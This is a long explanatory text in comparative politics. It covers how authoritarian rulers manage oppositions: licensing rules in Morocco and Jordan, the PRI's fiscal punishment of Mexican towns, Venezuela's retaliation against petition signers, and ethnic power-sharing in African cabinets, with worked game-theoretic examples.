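Just before the Arab uprisings of 2011, Egypt, Libya, Syria and Tunisia relied more on repression than on legal recognition, and all four then suffered severe turmoil. In Algeria, Jordan, Kuwait and Morocco, where regimes recognized more of their opponents, the opposition mostly demanded reform rather than the ruler's removal. In Yemen, however, the regime had legalized all four opposition groups, and they still called for its fall. This contradicts the idea that legal status makes opponents more moderate, but it fits Lust-Okar's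 theory rather well. Islamists and socialists were both legal, so neither risked extra punishment for working with the other, and they had been allies for years before 2011.

Tunisia is harder to explain. In 2005, during a hunger strike for political freedoms, leaders of licensed parties formed an alliance with the banned Islamist movement Ennahda and with banned leftists, although divided rules should have deterred them. Legal parties fear losing a licence only if it is valuable, and a likely reason these parties were not deterred is that Ben Ali's regime harassed its licensed critics so heavily that a licence was worth little. In the example above, joint protest beats protesting alone early in the crisis if the licence is worth less than about 6.7.

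### Morocco in 2011 and after the agreement with Israel

In February 2011, Moroccan leftists marched for political reform with al-Adl wal-Ihsan, an Islamist group excluded from formal politics. Most of the large parliamentary parties stayed away, including the Islamist Justice and Development Party (PJD), so the alliance consisted mainly of people with little legal standing to lose. The king promised a new constitution on 9 March, and his security forces repressed some of the protesters. The alliance ended when al-Adl withdrew on 18 December. According to SEPAD's *Leftist-Islamist cross-ideological opposition and cooperation in Morocco*, al-Adl left because of internal disagreements and because it did not want to disrupt the first Islamist-led government, headed by the PJD.

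The unions fit Lust-Okar's prediction less well. Although they were legal, members of Islamist and leftist unions joined the protests with shared demands over pay and the royal family's business interests. According to Good Authority, the regime feared the unions more than the young activists because earlier labour protests had turned into urban riots. The threat of punishment had evidently not kept union members at home, so in April the government agreed to raise public-sector salaries to restore calm.

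Protests about Gaza allow a comparison of the same country under different limits on what legal parties may say. During the 2008–09 war, the king's position was close to the protesters'. Activists outside formal politics started the demonstrations, and ministers and party leaders soon joined them at the front of national marches. A leading activist had explained the cause's appeal in 2007, saying that organizers could bring out millions of people for Palestine but not over the price of bread or the constitution.

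In December 2020, Morocco normalized relations with Israel as part of a deal in which the United States recognized Moroccan sovereignty over Western Sahara. Criticizing the relationship now meant criticizing the king's policy. When war began in Gaza in October 2023, most parties in parliament condemned the violence but avoided attacking the agreement. Leftists and al-Adl led the opposition to the agreement through a new alliance, which held protests in many towns every Friday. The alliance kept out the PJD, which had led the government that signed the agreement and had lost most of its seats in 2021.

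Legal parties had marched beside excluded groups when the king approved of the cause, and most of them stopped challenging his policy when he did not. This is good evidence that they were avoiding punishment, not just Islamists. But the separation was incomplete, since an older committee that included the PJD and the socialists helped organize some of the national rallies and launched a petition to end diplomatic relations with Israel. Legal parties could apparently still join rallies for Palestinians safely if they chose their words carefully.

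### Jordan since the ban on the Brotherhood

Jordan's Muslim Brotherhood founded a party, the Islamic Action Front, in 1993. Ağralı (2025), in *Jordanian and Moroccan Opposition in the Post Arab Spring Era*, blames the party's poor results after 2011 on its confrontational strategy, which a rising hawkish faction favoured. Morocco's PJD was more accommodating and led two governments. Ağralı considers the two regimes similar enough to attribute the difference to the parties' choices. Under Lust-Okar's theory, the difference could also come from the regimes' rules, which had been unified in Jordan and divided in Morocco, so that confrontation carried different risks in each country. Two cases are too few to show whether the parties' choices or the rules mattered more.

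The Front won 31 of 138 seats in the September 2024 election, its best result. In April 2025 the authorities announced that they had arrested 16 people over an alleged plot involving rockets and drones. Days later, the interior minister banned the Brotherhood, closed its offices and made it illegal to promote its ideas. The police searched the Front's headquarters, but the party remained legal.

The government had outlawed one part of the Islamist movement, the Brotherhood, but left another, the Front, legal. In 2026 the Front became the Ummah Party to satisfy a legal requirement, and before Eid al-Adha the authorities released Islamist leaders and activists on bail but kept the investigations open. Al-Manar's *Jordan's Islamists* (2026) reports that officials told the movement to accept that the Brotherhood no longer existed in law and to work through the licensed party. The election commission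 can monitor how that party makes decisions and who votes in its internal elections. Hundreds of Brotherhood activists have not joined, some for political reasons but more for personal ones.

The Ummah Party's position is close to the bargain Lust-Okar describes. The party has seats and a licence, and it could lose both by cooperating openly with the Brotherhood. But its members often belong to the Brotherhood too, or are old colleagues of people who do, so the two will be much harder to keep apart than Moroccan socialists and Islamists.

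The bargain also works only if the party believes that obedience will protect it, and further prosecutions weaken that belief. In July 2026 one of its MPs, Hassan al-Riyati, lost his seat after a court sentenced him to two years in prison (Al-Montasaf, *Jordan: Brotherhood MP Loses Seat*, 2026). Moderate Islamist leaders have asked the authorities for fewer arrests and more time to bring their supporters into the party.

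The state can also revoke a party's licence without accusing it of disloyalty. In September 2026, Jordan's highest court dissolved the Al-Ghad party because it had not submitted its final accounts, according to Al-Maqar's *Election Commission: Jordanian Al-Ghad Party Dissolved* (2026).

### Russia's tolerated parties

Vladimir Putin's government allowed the Communists, the Liberal Democrats and A Just Russia to sit in parliament, where they could criticize ministers and compete for regional posts, but repeatedly refused to register a party led by Alexei Navalny, an anti-corruption campaigner. Politicians from the legal parties risked punishment if they joined the excluded opposition in the streets. Gennady Gudkov, a member of parliament for A Just Russia, became prominent in the protests of 2011–12. Parliament expelled him in September 2012, officially over his business activities, and his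 party expelled him the following year.

Navalny used his "Smart Voting" campaign to direct votes to the tolerated parties without needing their consent. He told supporters to back whichever candidate had the best chance of beating the ruling party in each district, often a Communist. The Communists could gain votes without marching beside him or signing an agreement, which made it harder for the government to punish them for the alliance. In 2021 a court declared Navalny's organizations extremist, and the authorities pressed Apple and Google to remove the Smart Voting app during that year's parliamentary election.

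## Rewarding loyal districts and punishing opposition ones: Mexico under the PRI

A ruler can use parliamentary seats and party licences to influence politicians. He can also put pressure on voters by sending public money to places that support him and withholding it from places that do not. This system is called a punishment regime, and the best-known example is Mexico under the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI), which governed from 1929 to 2000. The PRI was a hegemonic party, meaning it won every national election for decades although other parties could compete.

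According to Magaloni, in *Voting for Autocracy* (2006), the party began as a truce among the commanders who had won the Mexican Revolution. They founded it after the 1928 murder of Álvaro Obregón, who had changed the constitution so that he could be president again. They wanted to share power without letting any one man keep it, so every president left after six years. In the 1930s, President Lázaro Cárdenas brought workers and peasants into the party with land reform and labour laws.

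The PRI's government massacred student protesters in the late 1960s, and tortured and killed left-wing militants in the 1970s. But in *Creating Competition*, Greene (2007) describes repression in Mexico as occasional, targeted and mostly a last resort when co-optation had failed. The party also rigged elections. On the night of the 1988 presidential election, it announced that the computer system had collapsed, and then gave its candidate, Carlos Salinas, 50.7% of the vote. Magaloni is certain there was fraud, but says the available evidence cannot establish whether Salinas would have lost without it. Before the 1980s, the PRI usually won by margins far too large for fraud to explain, and in most rural districts nobody ran against it.

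The PRI was not always popular, either. In 1994, after a decade that included Mexico's worst economic crisis since the Great Depression, 43% of the voters who judged the party's economic record most harshly still planned to vote for it, according to research by Magaloni that Greene cites.

### The punishment game

Diaz-Cayeros, Magaloni and Weingast (2008) explain such votes with a simple game in *Tragic Brilliance*. Weingast (2003) sets out the steps in *The Performance and Stability of Federalism, Mexican Style*. A town elects a PRI or an opposition mayor. The national government, which the PRI controls, sees the result and then either sends the town its full share of public money or withholds some of it.

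This was a serious threat because towns had little money of their own. On average, local governments received 80% of their funds from higher levels of government, according to a Hoover Institution account of the research. The states could not make up the difference. Their own taxes provided 45% of their revenue in the early 1970s but only 3% after 1980, because the national government had persuaded them to give up most of their taxing powers in return for a share of national revenue.

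Suppose a town gets 20 per head from local taxes and 80 from the national government, which will withhold 25 if the town elects the opposition. Most voters prefer the opposition, and having an honest mayor is worth an extra 15 to them.

| Mayor | National government's response | Value to the town's voters |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition | Pays in full | 20 + 80 + 15 = 115 |
| PRI | Pays in full | 20 + 80 = 100 |
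| Opposition | Withholds 25 | 20 + 55 + 15 = 90 |
| PRI | Withholds 25 | 20 + 55 = 75 |

The voters would most like an opposition mayor and full payment, but the PRI has no reason to fund its opponents. That leaves voters to choose between 100 and 90, so they elect the PRI. The threat works as long as the money at stake is worth more to them than a change of party.

Unlike sending in the police, withholding money costs the government nothing, and if the threat succeeds, the government doesn't have to carry it out. But the PRI could cheat a loyal town by withholding the 25 after the town had voted for it. Weingast answers that the game repeats, so a town that gets nothing for its loyalty can switch sides at the next election. That makes the PRI's promise easier to believe, although the game simply assumes that the PRI would rather pay its supporters than keep the money.

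The game also treats a town as if one swing voter made the decision. In a real election, one vote almost never decides who becomes mayor, so a voter could back the opposition with little effect on the town's budget. If many people reasoned this way, the threat would be weaker than in the game.

Weingast applies the same logic to businesses and politicians. Companies relied on the government for import protection, permits and cheap credit, and could lose all of these by backing the opposition. Politicians could not run for re-election, and a governor whose state depended on national money could not easily use the office to build his own following.

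### Why defection can spread suddenly

If only one town votes against the PRI, it changes its mayor but leaves the PRI in charge of the national budget. If enough towns do so together, the PRI loses national power and can no longer punish any of them.

In the example, suppose a national opposition government would pay every town in full. A town that stays with the PRI then gets 100 whoever wins nationally. A town that defects gets 90 if the PRI keeps national power and 115 if it loses. If the opposition has a 40% chance of winning nationally, defecting is worth 100 on average (60% of 90 plus 40% of 115), the same as staying loyal. If the chance is any higher, the town does better on average by defecting.

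Towns that like the opposition more will defect at a lower chance of it winning nationally. If an opposition mayor is worth 20 to a town, it will defect once that chance passes 20%. If he is worth only 10, it will wait until the chance passes 60%. The first defections can therefore set off others. When the towns that like the opposition most elect its mayors and suffer no disaster, the opposition looks more likely to win nationally, so the next group defects, which raises its chances again. A ruling party's support can look solid for decades and then collapse within a few years, even if nobody's opinion of the party has changed.

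The PRI therefore had a reason to want enormous victories even though narrow ones would have kept it in office. Magaloni describes how it painted towns in its colours, filled its rallies and worked to get a high turnout to look invincible. She thinks the main audience was the PRI's own politicians, who were its most dangerous potential challengers.

### Did the PRI punish opposition towns?

The PRI had two main rivals by the 1990s. The National Action Party (PAN), on the right, was strongest in richer, more urban places. The Party of the Democratic Revolution (PRD), on the left, grew out of a split in the PRI in the late 1980s and was strongest in poorer, more rural places.

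Diaz-Cayeros and his co-authors studied the 1997 budgets of 1,840 of Mexico's 2,417 municipalities. Weingast reports that municipalities that elected the PRI received an average of 132 pesos per head, compared with 106 for those that elected the PRD and 95 for those that elected the PAN. Municipalities that the opposition won narrowly received no more than those it won easily.

Both PAN towns and the PRD's poorer towns received less, so a funding formula that favoured poor areas might explain the PAN's shortfall but not the PRD's. Where the PAN held the governorship, it rewarded its own municipalities and punished the PRI's. This is further evidence that politics drove the differences, but it also means the PRI was not the only party to use public money this way. The figures come from a year when the system was already failing, so they may understate how severe the punishment had been.

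The PRI also punished opposition towns in subtler ways. Victoria Rodríguez, whose research Weingast cites, found that officials delayed money they had already promised to these towns, especially before elections. Mexicans called the practice *tortuguismo*, from the word for tortoise. The party also used its influence over banks to deny these towns credit. PAN officials who governed between 1983 and 1986 said they received fewer and smaller special projects, such as hospitals and roads.

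PRONASOL, an anti-poverty programme that ran from 1989 to 1994 under President Salinas, fits the punishment game less well. Weingast cites studies of the programme, one of them by Magaloni and colleagues, to support his claim that the government distributed money according to electoral criteria. He adds that ruling parties in Latin America tend to spend anti-poverty money where they need votes, and that how much a district receives often has no statistical relationship with how poor it is. In the punishment game, however, the ruling party pays all its supporters about equally and cuts off only the defectors. Weingast expects a party in a competitive democracy to spend most on the places that could go either way. If PRONASOL's money did go where the PRI needed votes, the party was already worried about losing them, which would be understandable after the 1988 election.

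### Why the opposition was unappealing

Fear of losing money can explain why people voted for a party they disliked. Another reason, according to Greene's resource theory, is that the alternatives were also unattractive. He develops the theory in the book *Why Dominant Parties Lose* (2007) and the shorter *Creating Competition*.

Greene identifies 16 dominant-party systems, in which one party governed for at least 20 years or four consecutive elections, although opponents could compete and it did not routinely falsify the outcome. Some of these systems were authoritarian, including Mexico, Malaysia and Singapore, while others, such as Italy, Japan and Sweden, were democracies. The 16 had about as many ethnic and linguistic divisions as democracies where power changed hands, and a similar number of seats per electoral district, but roughly one fewer serious party. Neither social divisions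 nor electoral rules seem to explain why their oppositions were so weak.

Greene argues that the ruling party used the state to pay for its campaigns. It could take money from state-owned companies or secret parts of the budget, give public jobs to supporters and collect kickbacks from businesses that needed protection. It could also use government vehicles, telephones and employees. Ambitious politicians joined the ruling party because it had the jobs. People who joined the opposition gave up those opportunities for a small chance of winning, and in authoritarian systems they also risked repression. Only people who strongly disagreed with the government were willing to do so, and they chose the opposition's policies. The opposition therefore had committed activists but took positions that most voters disliked.

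In his mathematical model, some activists mainly want to promote a cause. They get some satisfaction from working for a party whose message they like even if it loses, and more if it is likely to win. Suppose an activist's benefit is the value he places on the party's message, multiplied by one plus the party's chance of winning, minus his personal loss from joining. Suppose also that the opposition has a 10% chance of winning, and that the loss is 3 for joining the opposition and zero for joining the ruling party.

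A moderate values the ruling party's message at 7 and the opposition's at 8. He would get 13.3 from the ruling party (7 × 1.9) and only 5.8 from the opposition (8 × 1.1, minus 3), so he joins the party he likes less. A radical who values the messages at 2 and 9 would get 3.8 from the ruling party and 6.9 from the opposition, so he joins the opposition. If each party has a 50% chance of winning and the cost of joining the opposition falls from 3 to 1, the moderate would get 10.5 from the ruling party and 11 from the opposition, so he joins the opposition too.

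People who mainly want to hold office are even more sensitive to the opposition's chance of winning. In Greene's model, none of them joins the opposition until that chance reaches about 12% at one level of cost, or about 48% at a higher level.

Greene tested the theory with a 1999 survey of leaders and activists from the PRI, PAN and PRD, which received 1,470 responses. He compared opposition members' views with conditions in the year they joined. Those who joined in the 1970s, when the state was large and repression was harsher, were further from the centre on economic policy than those who joined in the late 1990s. The PAN's early recruits were further to the right, and the left's were further to the left. The share of opposition recruits who wanted to run for office also grew. On the left, it rose from about 55% of those who joined in the 1970s to nearly 70% of those who joined in the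 late 1990s.

These results fit the theory, but Greene's statistical models account for only 10% to 12% of the variation in members' views. He had no direct measure of the PRI's money before 1994, so he used the share of the economy that belonged to state-owned companies. That share shrank while Mexico was changing in many other ways, though Greene found that neither national income per head nor economic growth in the year people joined could account for the pattern. The surveys also missed everyone who had left politics before 1999.

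### How the PRI lost power

Mexico's debt crisis began in 1982. *Constrained to the Core* (Greene 2007) reports that 89% of respondents in a 1986 poll rated the economy as bad or very bad, and that in 1988, 76% thought the opposition would manage it at least as well as the PRI. The party still held the presidency until 2000.

Greene attributes the delay to the PRI losing its popularity before it lost its money. State-owned companies' share of the economy peaked at 22.3% in 1983. The government had also nationalized the banks in 1982, which drove angry business owners into the PAN and pushed that party's economic policies further to the right. So the opposition moved away from the average voter just when the government was most vulnerable.

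Then the government began selling state companies. Their share of the economy fell by 60% between 1982 and 1994, and was down to 5.5% by 2000. With fewer jobs and less money to hand out, the PRI first turned to private donors and then set up public campaign funding that gave increasing amounts to its rivals. Its share of campaign spending fell from 72% in 1994 to 38% in 2000. A reform in 1996 also made the national election authority independent of the government. Greene finds that the PRI's solid support fell from 60% of the electorate in 1983 to 32% in the late 1990s. Many of the voters it lost became independents, and by then the opposition parties were moderate enough to attract them.

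The punishment game puts more emphasis on trade. After the debt crisis, Mexico opened its economy, and many towns began to earn money from exports to the United States or from relatives working there. An opposition mayor who provided reliable services could help local businesses grow and then collect more in taxes and fees. In the earlier example, if local revenue under an opposition mayor rises from 20 to 35, the town gets 105 by defecting and 100 by staying loyal. Budget cuts have a similar effect. If the government can afford to pay loyal towns only 65 instead of 80, a town gets 85 by staying loyal and 90 by defecting, even if it has no export income.

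For example, local revenue in Ciudad Juárez, on the US border, increased by 300% in 1984, the first year of the city's PAN government. Within a few years the city went from relying on the state for about 70% of its money to raising more than 70% itself.

Weingast reports a broader test of which parties governed Mexico's municipalities in 1995. The opposition was more likely to govern where the state traded more with other countries, where more of the municipality's people lived in the United States, and where the local economy was growing faster. Trade and migration both helped the PAN, while migration helped the PRD most. The test controlled for income, literacy, rural population and region. But it covered a single year, so it can't show that trade came before defection, and migrants may have sent home political ideas as well as money.

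The opposition won about 8% of single-member congressional districts in 1994 and nearly 50% in 1997, when the PRI lost its majority in the lower house for the first time. The Hoover Institution account treats this jump as evidence of tipping, in which some voters' defection encourages others to defect. However, a currency crisis in December 1994 had caused a deep recession, which could have turned voters across the country against the PRI without any such encouragement. In a single-member system, a party can also lose many seats after a moderate loss of votes. In 2000, the PAN's Vicente Fox won the presidency without the PRD, whereas some other electoral autocracies have been beaten by broad coalitions.

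Greene and Magaloni agree that the PRI's control of public money kept it in power, but they differ on how. In the game Magaloni developed with her co-authors, many people already prefer the opposition but are afraid to vote for it, whereas in Greene's theory, many voters dislike the opposition's policies. If Greene is right, a moderate and well-funded opposition might have won much earlier, but if Magaloni is right, even a moderate opposition would have struggled in towns that depended on the national government.

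The growth in independents supports Greene's theory, because people who had secretly preferred the opposition should have moved straight to it. But towns with outside income defected first, which the punishment game predicts and his theory does not explain. Both mechanisms were probably at work. The opposition became more moderate in the same years that the PRI ran short of money, so Mexico's experience cannot show which mattered more.

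Greene and Magaloni also differ on fraud. Greene treats it as a last resort for close elections, after the ruling party's other advantages have failed. Magaloni treats the conditions that allow a party to steal an election, or stop it from doing so, as central to how these regimes end. The PRI cheated in 1988 and handed over power peacefully 12 years later, so a theory of its fall also has to explain why it did not cheat again.

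### Punishing individuals in Venezuela

The PRI could see how a town had voted but not how each person had. When it cut a town's budget, its supporters there suffered too, while opponents in loyal towns escaped punishment.

Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela had a more precise tool, a record of which individuals had petitioned against him. From late 2002, the opposition organized three petitions for a vote to remove him, and more than 4.7 million people signed at least one. The signatures were public. In October 2003, Chávez warned on television that the signers' names would be "registered for history", and a billboard in Caracas read "Your Vote is Secret, Your Signature is Not." A pro-government legislator, Luis Tascón, posted the names online. The third petition forced a recall vote in August 2004, which Chávez won with 59%. Afterwards, a computer program called Maisanta spread through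 government offices. Anyone with a person's identity number could use it to check whether that person had signed the third petition.

Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues (2009), in *The Price of Political Opposition*, used the same database to measure how signing affected pay and employment. They matched voters to national household surveys from 1997 to 2006 by neighbourhood, date of birth and sex, then compared signers with non-signers over time. The differences in pay and employment between the two groups were stable until 2004. In 2005 and 2006, signers' earnings fell by about 5% relative to non-signers', and their employment rate fell by 1.5 percentage points. The journal version (Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues, 2011) puts the fall in employment at 1.3 points.

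Almost all the loss fell on people who signed the third petition, whose earnings dropped by about 9%. People who signed only the earlier ones, and so did not appear as signers in Maisanta, had no measurable loss. This is strong evidence that officials used the list, because a slump that hurt Chávez's opponents in general should have hurt both groups. Hsieh and colleagues also found no drop in pay among non-signers in the occupations and industries where signers were most common. Signers became less likely to work for the government and more likely to have informal jobs, which usually pay less and offer less security. Some of the difference could still come from the signers themselves. They signed the third petition after the threats had begun, so they may have been more outspoken at work or readier to quit.

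The study shows that opposition was expensive, but not that the expense deterred people. Earlier threats had not stopped them from signing the third petition, which gathered nearly 3.5 million signatures, up from 2.8 million for the second. When the electoral council said it could not verify 1.2 million of the signatures, more than half of those signers came in person to confirm theirs.

Punishing people through their jobs can also hurt the government, since it may replace good employees with worse ones. Hsieh and colleagues estimate that moving workers into less suitable jobs cost Venezuela about 3% of its GDP. The figure is rough because it assumes that workers and employers share equally in the benefits of a good match.

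In Venezuelan towns, holding local office did not secure loyalty to the ruling party. *Incumbency Effect in Competitive Autocracies* (Di Bonifacio, Merzoni and Trombetta, 2024) compares municipalities where the ruling party narrowly won the mayor's office with those where the opposition narrowly won it. Luck often decides close races, so the two groups should have been similar beforehand. The ruling party's municipalities were 24 percentage points less likely to choose a pro-regime mayor at later elections, so any extra money or favours that came with a loyal mayor were not enough to keep him in office.

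## Sharing cabinet posts among ethnic rivals in Africa

In much of Africa after independence, leaders who lost their share of government could call on armed followers. Political support there often runs along ethnic lines, and the president and cabinet hold most of the power, so rulers have used cabinet posts to keep rival ethnic groups cooperative. Ministers get a large salary and often a car, a house and first-class travel, as Meng, Paine and Powell describe in *Authoritarian Power Sharing* (2023), and they can steer government contracts to relatives and supporters.

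A ministry also brings a rival close to the president and his soldiers, which gives the rival's group the access it needs for a coup. But a group with no place in government may rebel. Roessler (2016) calls this dilemma the coup–civil war trap.

Suspicion grew quickly in Uganda's first years of independence. President Milton Obote purged Baganda soldiers from the army after Baganda leaders protested against him, and replaced them with fellow northerners. After two attempts on his life, he also began to suspect his protégé Idi Amin, who was recruiting a following from his own ethnic group. Obote decided to rely on officers from his own group, the Langi, and from the allied Acholi. Amin expected to lose his position, so he seized power in January 1971.

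### Why a ruler might risk a civil war

The table shows a ruler's yearly risk of overthrow if he includes a rival group and if he excludes it, assuming that a third of coup attempts succeed.

| Rival group | Chance of a coup attempt | Chance of a rebellion | Risk of overthrow if 10% of rebellions succeed | Risk of overthrow if 40% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In government | 9% | 1% | 3.1% | 3.4% |
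| Excluded | 3% | 10% | 2% | 5% |

Excluding an ethnic rival group from the cabinet makes a rebellion ten times as likely. But if rebels rarely win, exclusion also makes the ruler safer, and most of the suffering from a rebellion falls on people far from the capital. He therefore has a reason to include the group only if its rebellion could reach him.

Roessler and Ohls, in *Self-Enforcing Power Sharing in Weak States*, argue that the ruling group needs to be strong too. This is probably because a rival who seizes power from a strong group can expect it to fight back, so he may prefer to keep his cabinet posts. Paine (2020), in *The Dictator’s Power‐Sharing Dilemma*, questions the standard view that a very strong outside threat forces a ruler to share power, since an ally inside the government can strike much faster than a rebel.

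### How many groups to include, and what to pay them

Francois, Rainer and Trebbi (2012), in *How Is Power Shared In Africa?*, model both dangers mathematically. The threat of revolution, which here includes civil war, determines how much of the population the ruler needs on his side, and the threat of a coup determines how many posts he must give each group.

In the model, each ethnic group has an elite whose members command equal numbers of ordinary followers. Followers of elites in government defend the ruler, and everyone else joins the revolt. The revolt's chance of success equals the excluded share of the population. If groups representing 80% of the population are in government, a revolt by the rest succeeds with probability 0.2.

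A revolution also drives away investors and leaves less for the winners to share. An excluded leader's present position has some value, because the ruler may fall for some other reason and the next ruler may include him. Suppose he values that position at 69, and his prospects would be worth 100 if the ruler fell today, which is roughly the ratio implied by the estimates of Francois and his co-authors. Suppose also that a revolution destroys 10% of the value of government, whoever wins.

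With 20% of the population excluded, the leader can expect 67.7 from a revolt (90% of the sum of 0.2 × 100 and 0.8 × 69), so he stays quiet. With 30% excluded, he can expect 70.5, so he revolts. The ruler therefore needs to include groups that represent about 75% of the population. If a revolution would destroy 19% of the value of government instead of 10%, the ruler needs to include only about 48%.

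The estimated model produces much the same result. When Francois and colleagues reduced the value that survives a revolution by a tenth, the average coalition shrank from 76.3% of the population to 48.3%, and the share of cabinet posts held by the leader's own group rose from 24.1% to 56.2%.

Coups work differently because their success does not depend on how many people take part. Any minister might get the chance to poison the president. To keep an insider loyal, the ruler must give him at least what he would gain as ruler multiplied by a coup's chance of success. If he would gain 40 as ruler (30 in private gains and 10 from his share of his group's posts) and a coup has a 35% chance of success, the ruler must give him at least 14.

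A member of a larger group who seized power would have to divide the leftover posts among more of his own people. If this cuts his share from 10 to 4, he will stay loyal for 11.9. The model therefore predicts that rulers will recruit large groups first, and that these groups will get more posts in total than small groups but fewer per head. When the threat of coups recedes, the ruler can give his partners fewer posts without dropping any of them. A 25% fall in a coup's chance of success raised the share of posts held by the leader's group from 24.1% to 34% and left the coalition's membership unchanged.

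### Cabinets in 15 countries

Francois and his co-authors collected the names of ministers in 15 African countries, including Nigeria, Kenya, Ghana and the Democratic Republic of Congo, from independence to 2004. They identified the ethnic group of more than 90% of the ministers.

The cabinets were much more inclusive than the usual image of an African dictatorship suggests. Excluding Liberia, ethnic groups with at least one minister made up 79.4% of the population on average. No leader's own group exceeded 30%, so presidents must have appointed ministers from other groups to reach that figure. Groups with at least a tenth of the population had a minister in 94.5% of the yearly records.

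For each additional percentage point of the population, an ethnic group held about 0.77 percentage points more of the cabinet posts. The leader's group received a bonus of about 11 points on top of this, which in a typical cabinet of 25 is the leader himself plus 1.75 ministers. The party forming a government in a parliamentary democracy gets a similar bonus. When Guinea's president Ahmed Sékou Touré died in 1984, power and the cabinet bonus passed from the Malinke to the Susu.

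The most powerful posts, such as defence, finance and justice, followed a similar pattern, but these appointments may be partly for show. Manda finds in *Minority Presidents, Coups, Civil Wars and Patronage in Africa* that presidents from minority groups favour their own group in cabinet appointments, but less so in top posts. Manda argues that this is because the public and other politicians watch those appointments more closely.

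It is harder to establish that fear produced these cabinets. Francois and his co-authors infer the cost of a revolution partly from the size of the coalitions, so their model's success in predicting that size is unsurprising. The coup estimates are a better check. In the ten countries with usable estimates, the model implies that coups succeed about 35% of the time, compared with an actual rate of 31.9% across the sample.

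The model, when estimated on cabinets up to 1980, also predicted later ones fairly well. It predicted coalitions representing 76.3% of the population, and the actual figure was 82.5%. However, a lasting custom of ethnic balance would also make early cabinets a good guide to later ones.

Two simpler explanations fit the data less well overall. One is that the leader's group takes everything, and the other is that the ruler picks ministers at random from the whole elite to appear fair. Random selection fit better only in the few democratic years.

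The model fails most clearly in Liberia. Until a coup in 1980, descendants of freed American slaves held about half of the cabinet posts, although they made up only about 4% of the population. American support allowed them to govern without the broad coalition that the model predicts they would need.

In *How Is Power Shared in Africa?*, the journal version of the study, Francois, Rainer and Trebbi (2015) contrast their results with the idea that one narrow ethnic group holds all the power until a coup transfers it to another. Their evidence against that idea is strong, but they count a group as part of the coalition even if it has only one minor ministry.

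### What ordinary members get

A person may get nothing from a minister of their own ethnic group. Francois and colleagues explore this by modeling the bargaining between a minister and his followers. He needs their support to keep his post, and they want a minister from their own group because it improves their chances of getting jobs, roads and school places.

Suppose a cabinet post brings in 100 that the minister can keep or share, and his followers value having a minister from their own group at another 40. If the two sides split the total gain of 140 equally, he keeps 70 and passes on 30. If relations between ethnic groups then worsen, and followers expect almost nothing from a minister of another group, they might value having their own at 80. He then keeps 90 and passes on 10. Ministers can therefore profit from ethnic hostility, and a cabinet that divides posts fairly among groups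 can leave most people in every group poor.

### What happens when rulers purge their allies

Roessler (2011), in *The Enemy Within*, asks why rulers exclude ethnic groups when doing so can lead to civil war. He studied sub-Saharan Africa using the Ethnic Power Relations dataset, which records each group's access to executive power, and his own data on the ethnicity of people who plotted coups and rebellions.

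He found that exclusion replaces the risk of a coup with the risk of a civil war. Rulers were more likely to exclude the allies who had helped them take power than to exclude other groups in the government. In the first three years after a purge, these former allies and their ethnic groups were sixteen times as likely to rebel as they had been at the top of the regime.

Former allies are dangerous because they have friends in the army and have already overthrown one government. In a review of Roessler's later book, Hendrix writes that the struggle escalates because the commitment problem leads each partner to put trusted people into the security forces in case another attempts a coup, which makes the others more afraid.

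Laurent Kabila's government in the Democratic Republic of Congo is one of the book's main cases. Kabila took power in 1997 with help from Rwanda and Congolese Tutsi. In July 1998 he ordered Rwandan troops to leave, and within days his former allies began a rebellion that grew into a five-year war.

The sixteenfold difference probably overstates the effect of the purge itself. Rulers tend to purge people they already suspect, some of whom may have been preparing to fight anyway. The result on coups has a similar problem, because a ruler who feels secure can risk keeping more rivals in government.

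### How cabinets can be balanced while rulers exclude rivals

A country can have both the purges Roessler describes and a near-proportional cabinet. For example, a president might dismiss a general from a rival group and appoint a lawyer from that group as education minister. The group's share of the cabinet would rise, but it would lose its influence over soldiers.

Meng and colleagues distinguish between sharing spoils and sharing power. A ruler shares power only if he gives his partner a way to punish him for breaking the deal, such as control of troops. But the partner can also use those troops to overthrow him. Many of the ministries that Francois and colleagues count may be spoils, which a ruler can distribute widely because they carry little risk of a coup.

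A coalition representing 80% of the population still excludes a fifth of it. Averages over time also hide short breakdowns, because a ruler can govern with a broad cabinet for 15 years and then start a war by purging one ally.

The two accounts conflict over whether a ruler can protect himself by sharing posts. In the model, a ruler who gives out enough posts prevents every coup and revolution. In Roessler's account, a partner who expects a purge may stage a coup however many ministries he has, as Amin did. The model probably describes ordinary years better than periods when partners stop trusting each other.

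A president can enlarge the cabinet to bring in a new partner without dismissing allies, who might then plot against him. If he has 20 ministries and wants to give the partner four, he can create four more. Leonardo Arriola's 2009 study, which Francois and colleagues cite, treats larger cabinets as a form of patronage and finds that they help African leaders stay in office. Part of the link could arise because leaders who are already secure have more time to add ministries. The extra salaries also come from the treasury, and the new ministries may not bring in much money or influence.

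### Why regimes that began as rebellions last longer

Some rulers can share even military power without much danger. Meng and Paine, in *Online Appendix for Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, examine African regimes whose founders won a war against a colonial power or an existing government. These rebels take office with their own army and commanders they have already trusted with their lives. The president can therefore let a comrade run the defence ministry, a post that many other African rulers keep for themselves.

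In most comparisons, rebel regimes were 4 to 7 percentage points less likely to collapse in a given year than other authoritarian regimes. If rebel regimes had a 3% chance of collapsing each year and other regimes had an 8% chance, 74% of rebel regimes and 43% of the others would survive for ten years. The odds of a successful coup were also about two-thirds to three-quarters lower in rebel regimes.

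Strong movements may both win wars and govern for a long time, in which case trust among comrades would matter less. Meng and Paine try to rule this out by using climate. Europeans settled mainly where they could farm, and settlers who feared losing their land resisted majority rule. The seven territories with the largest European population shares all had major liberation wars, compared with one of the 25 with the smallest. Regimes that came out of wars in places suited to European farming were also more durable, by an estimated 8 to 10 percentage points a year. But settlers also left behind railways, commercial farms and government offices, which could have made later regimes more durable.

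Kabila was a victorious rebel too, and his coalition lasted little more than a year. His war took only about seven months and relied heavily on Rwanda's army, so he and his commanders had little time to build the trust that Meng and Paine describe.

### Whether exclusion causes civil war

Many statistical studies link the exclusion of ethnic groups to civil war, but the war may have come before the exclusion. *Does Ethnopolitical Exclusion Cause Civil War Onset via Grievances?* (2025) examines 15 major civil wars that began between 1991 and 2021, in which rebels fought on behalf of an excluded group. For each war, it looks for evidence that, before the fighting began, members of the group had demanded a share of power and the government had refused.

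Nine cases fit this sequence. In some of them, the government made no serious concessions and attacked the group indiscriminately, which drove more people towards the rebels. In others, it alternated between concessions and refusals, which made the group better able to organize but left its demands unmet. Governments tended to make these mistakes when they were too weak to repress selectively, by identifying and punishing the actual dissidents, or to keep to any single policy.

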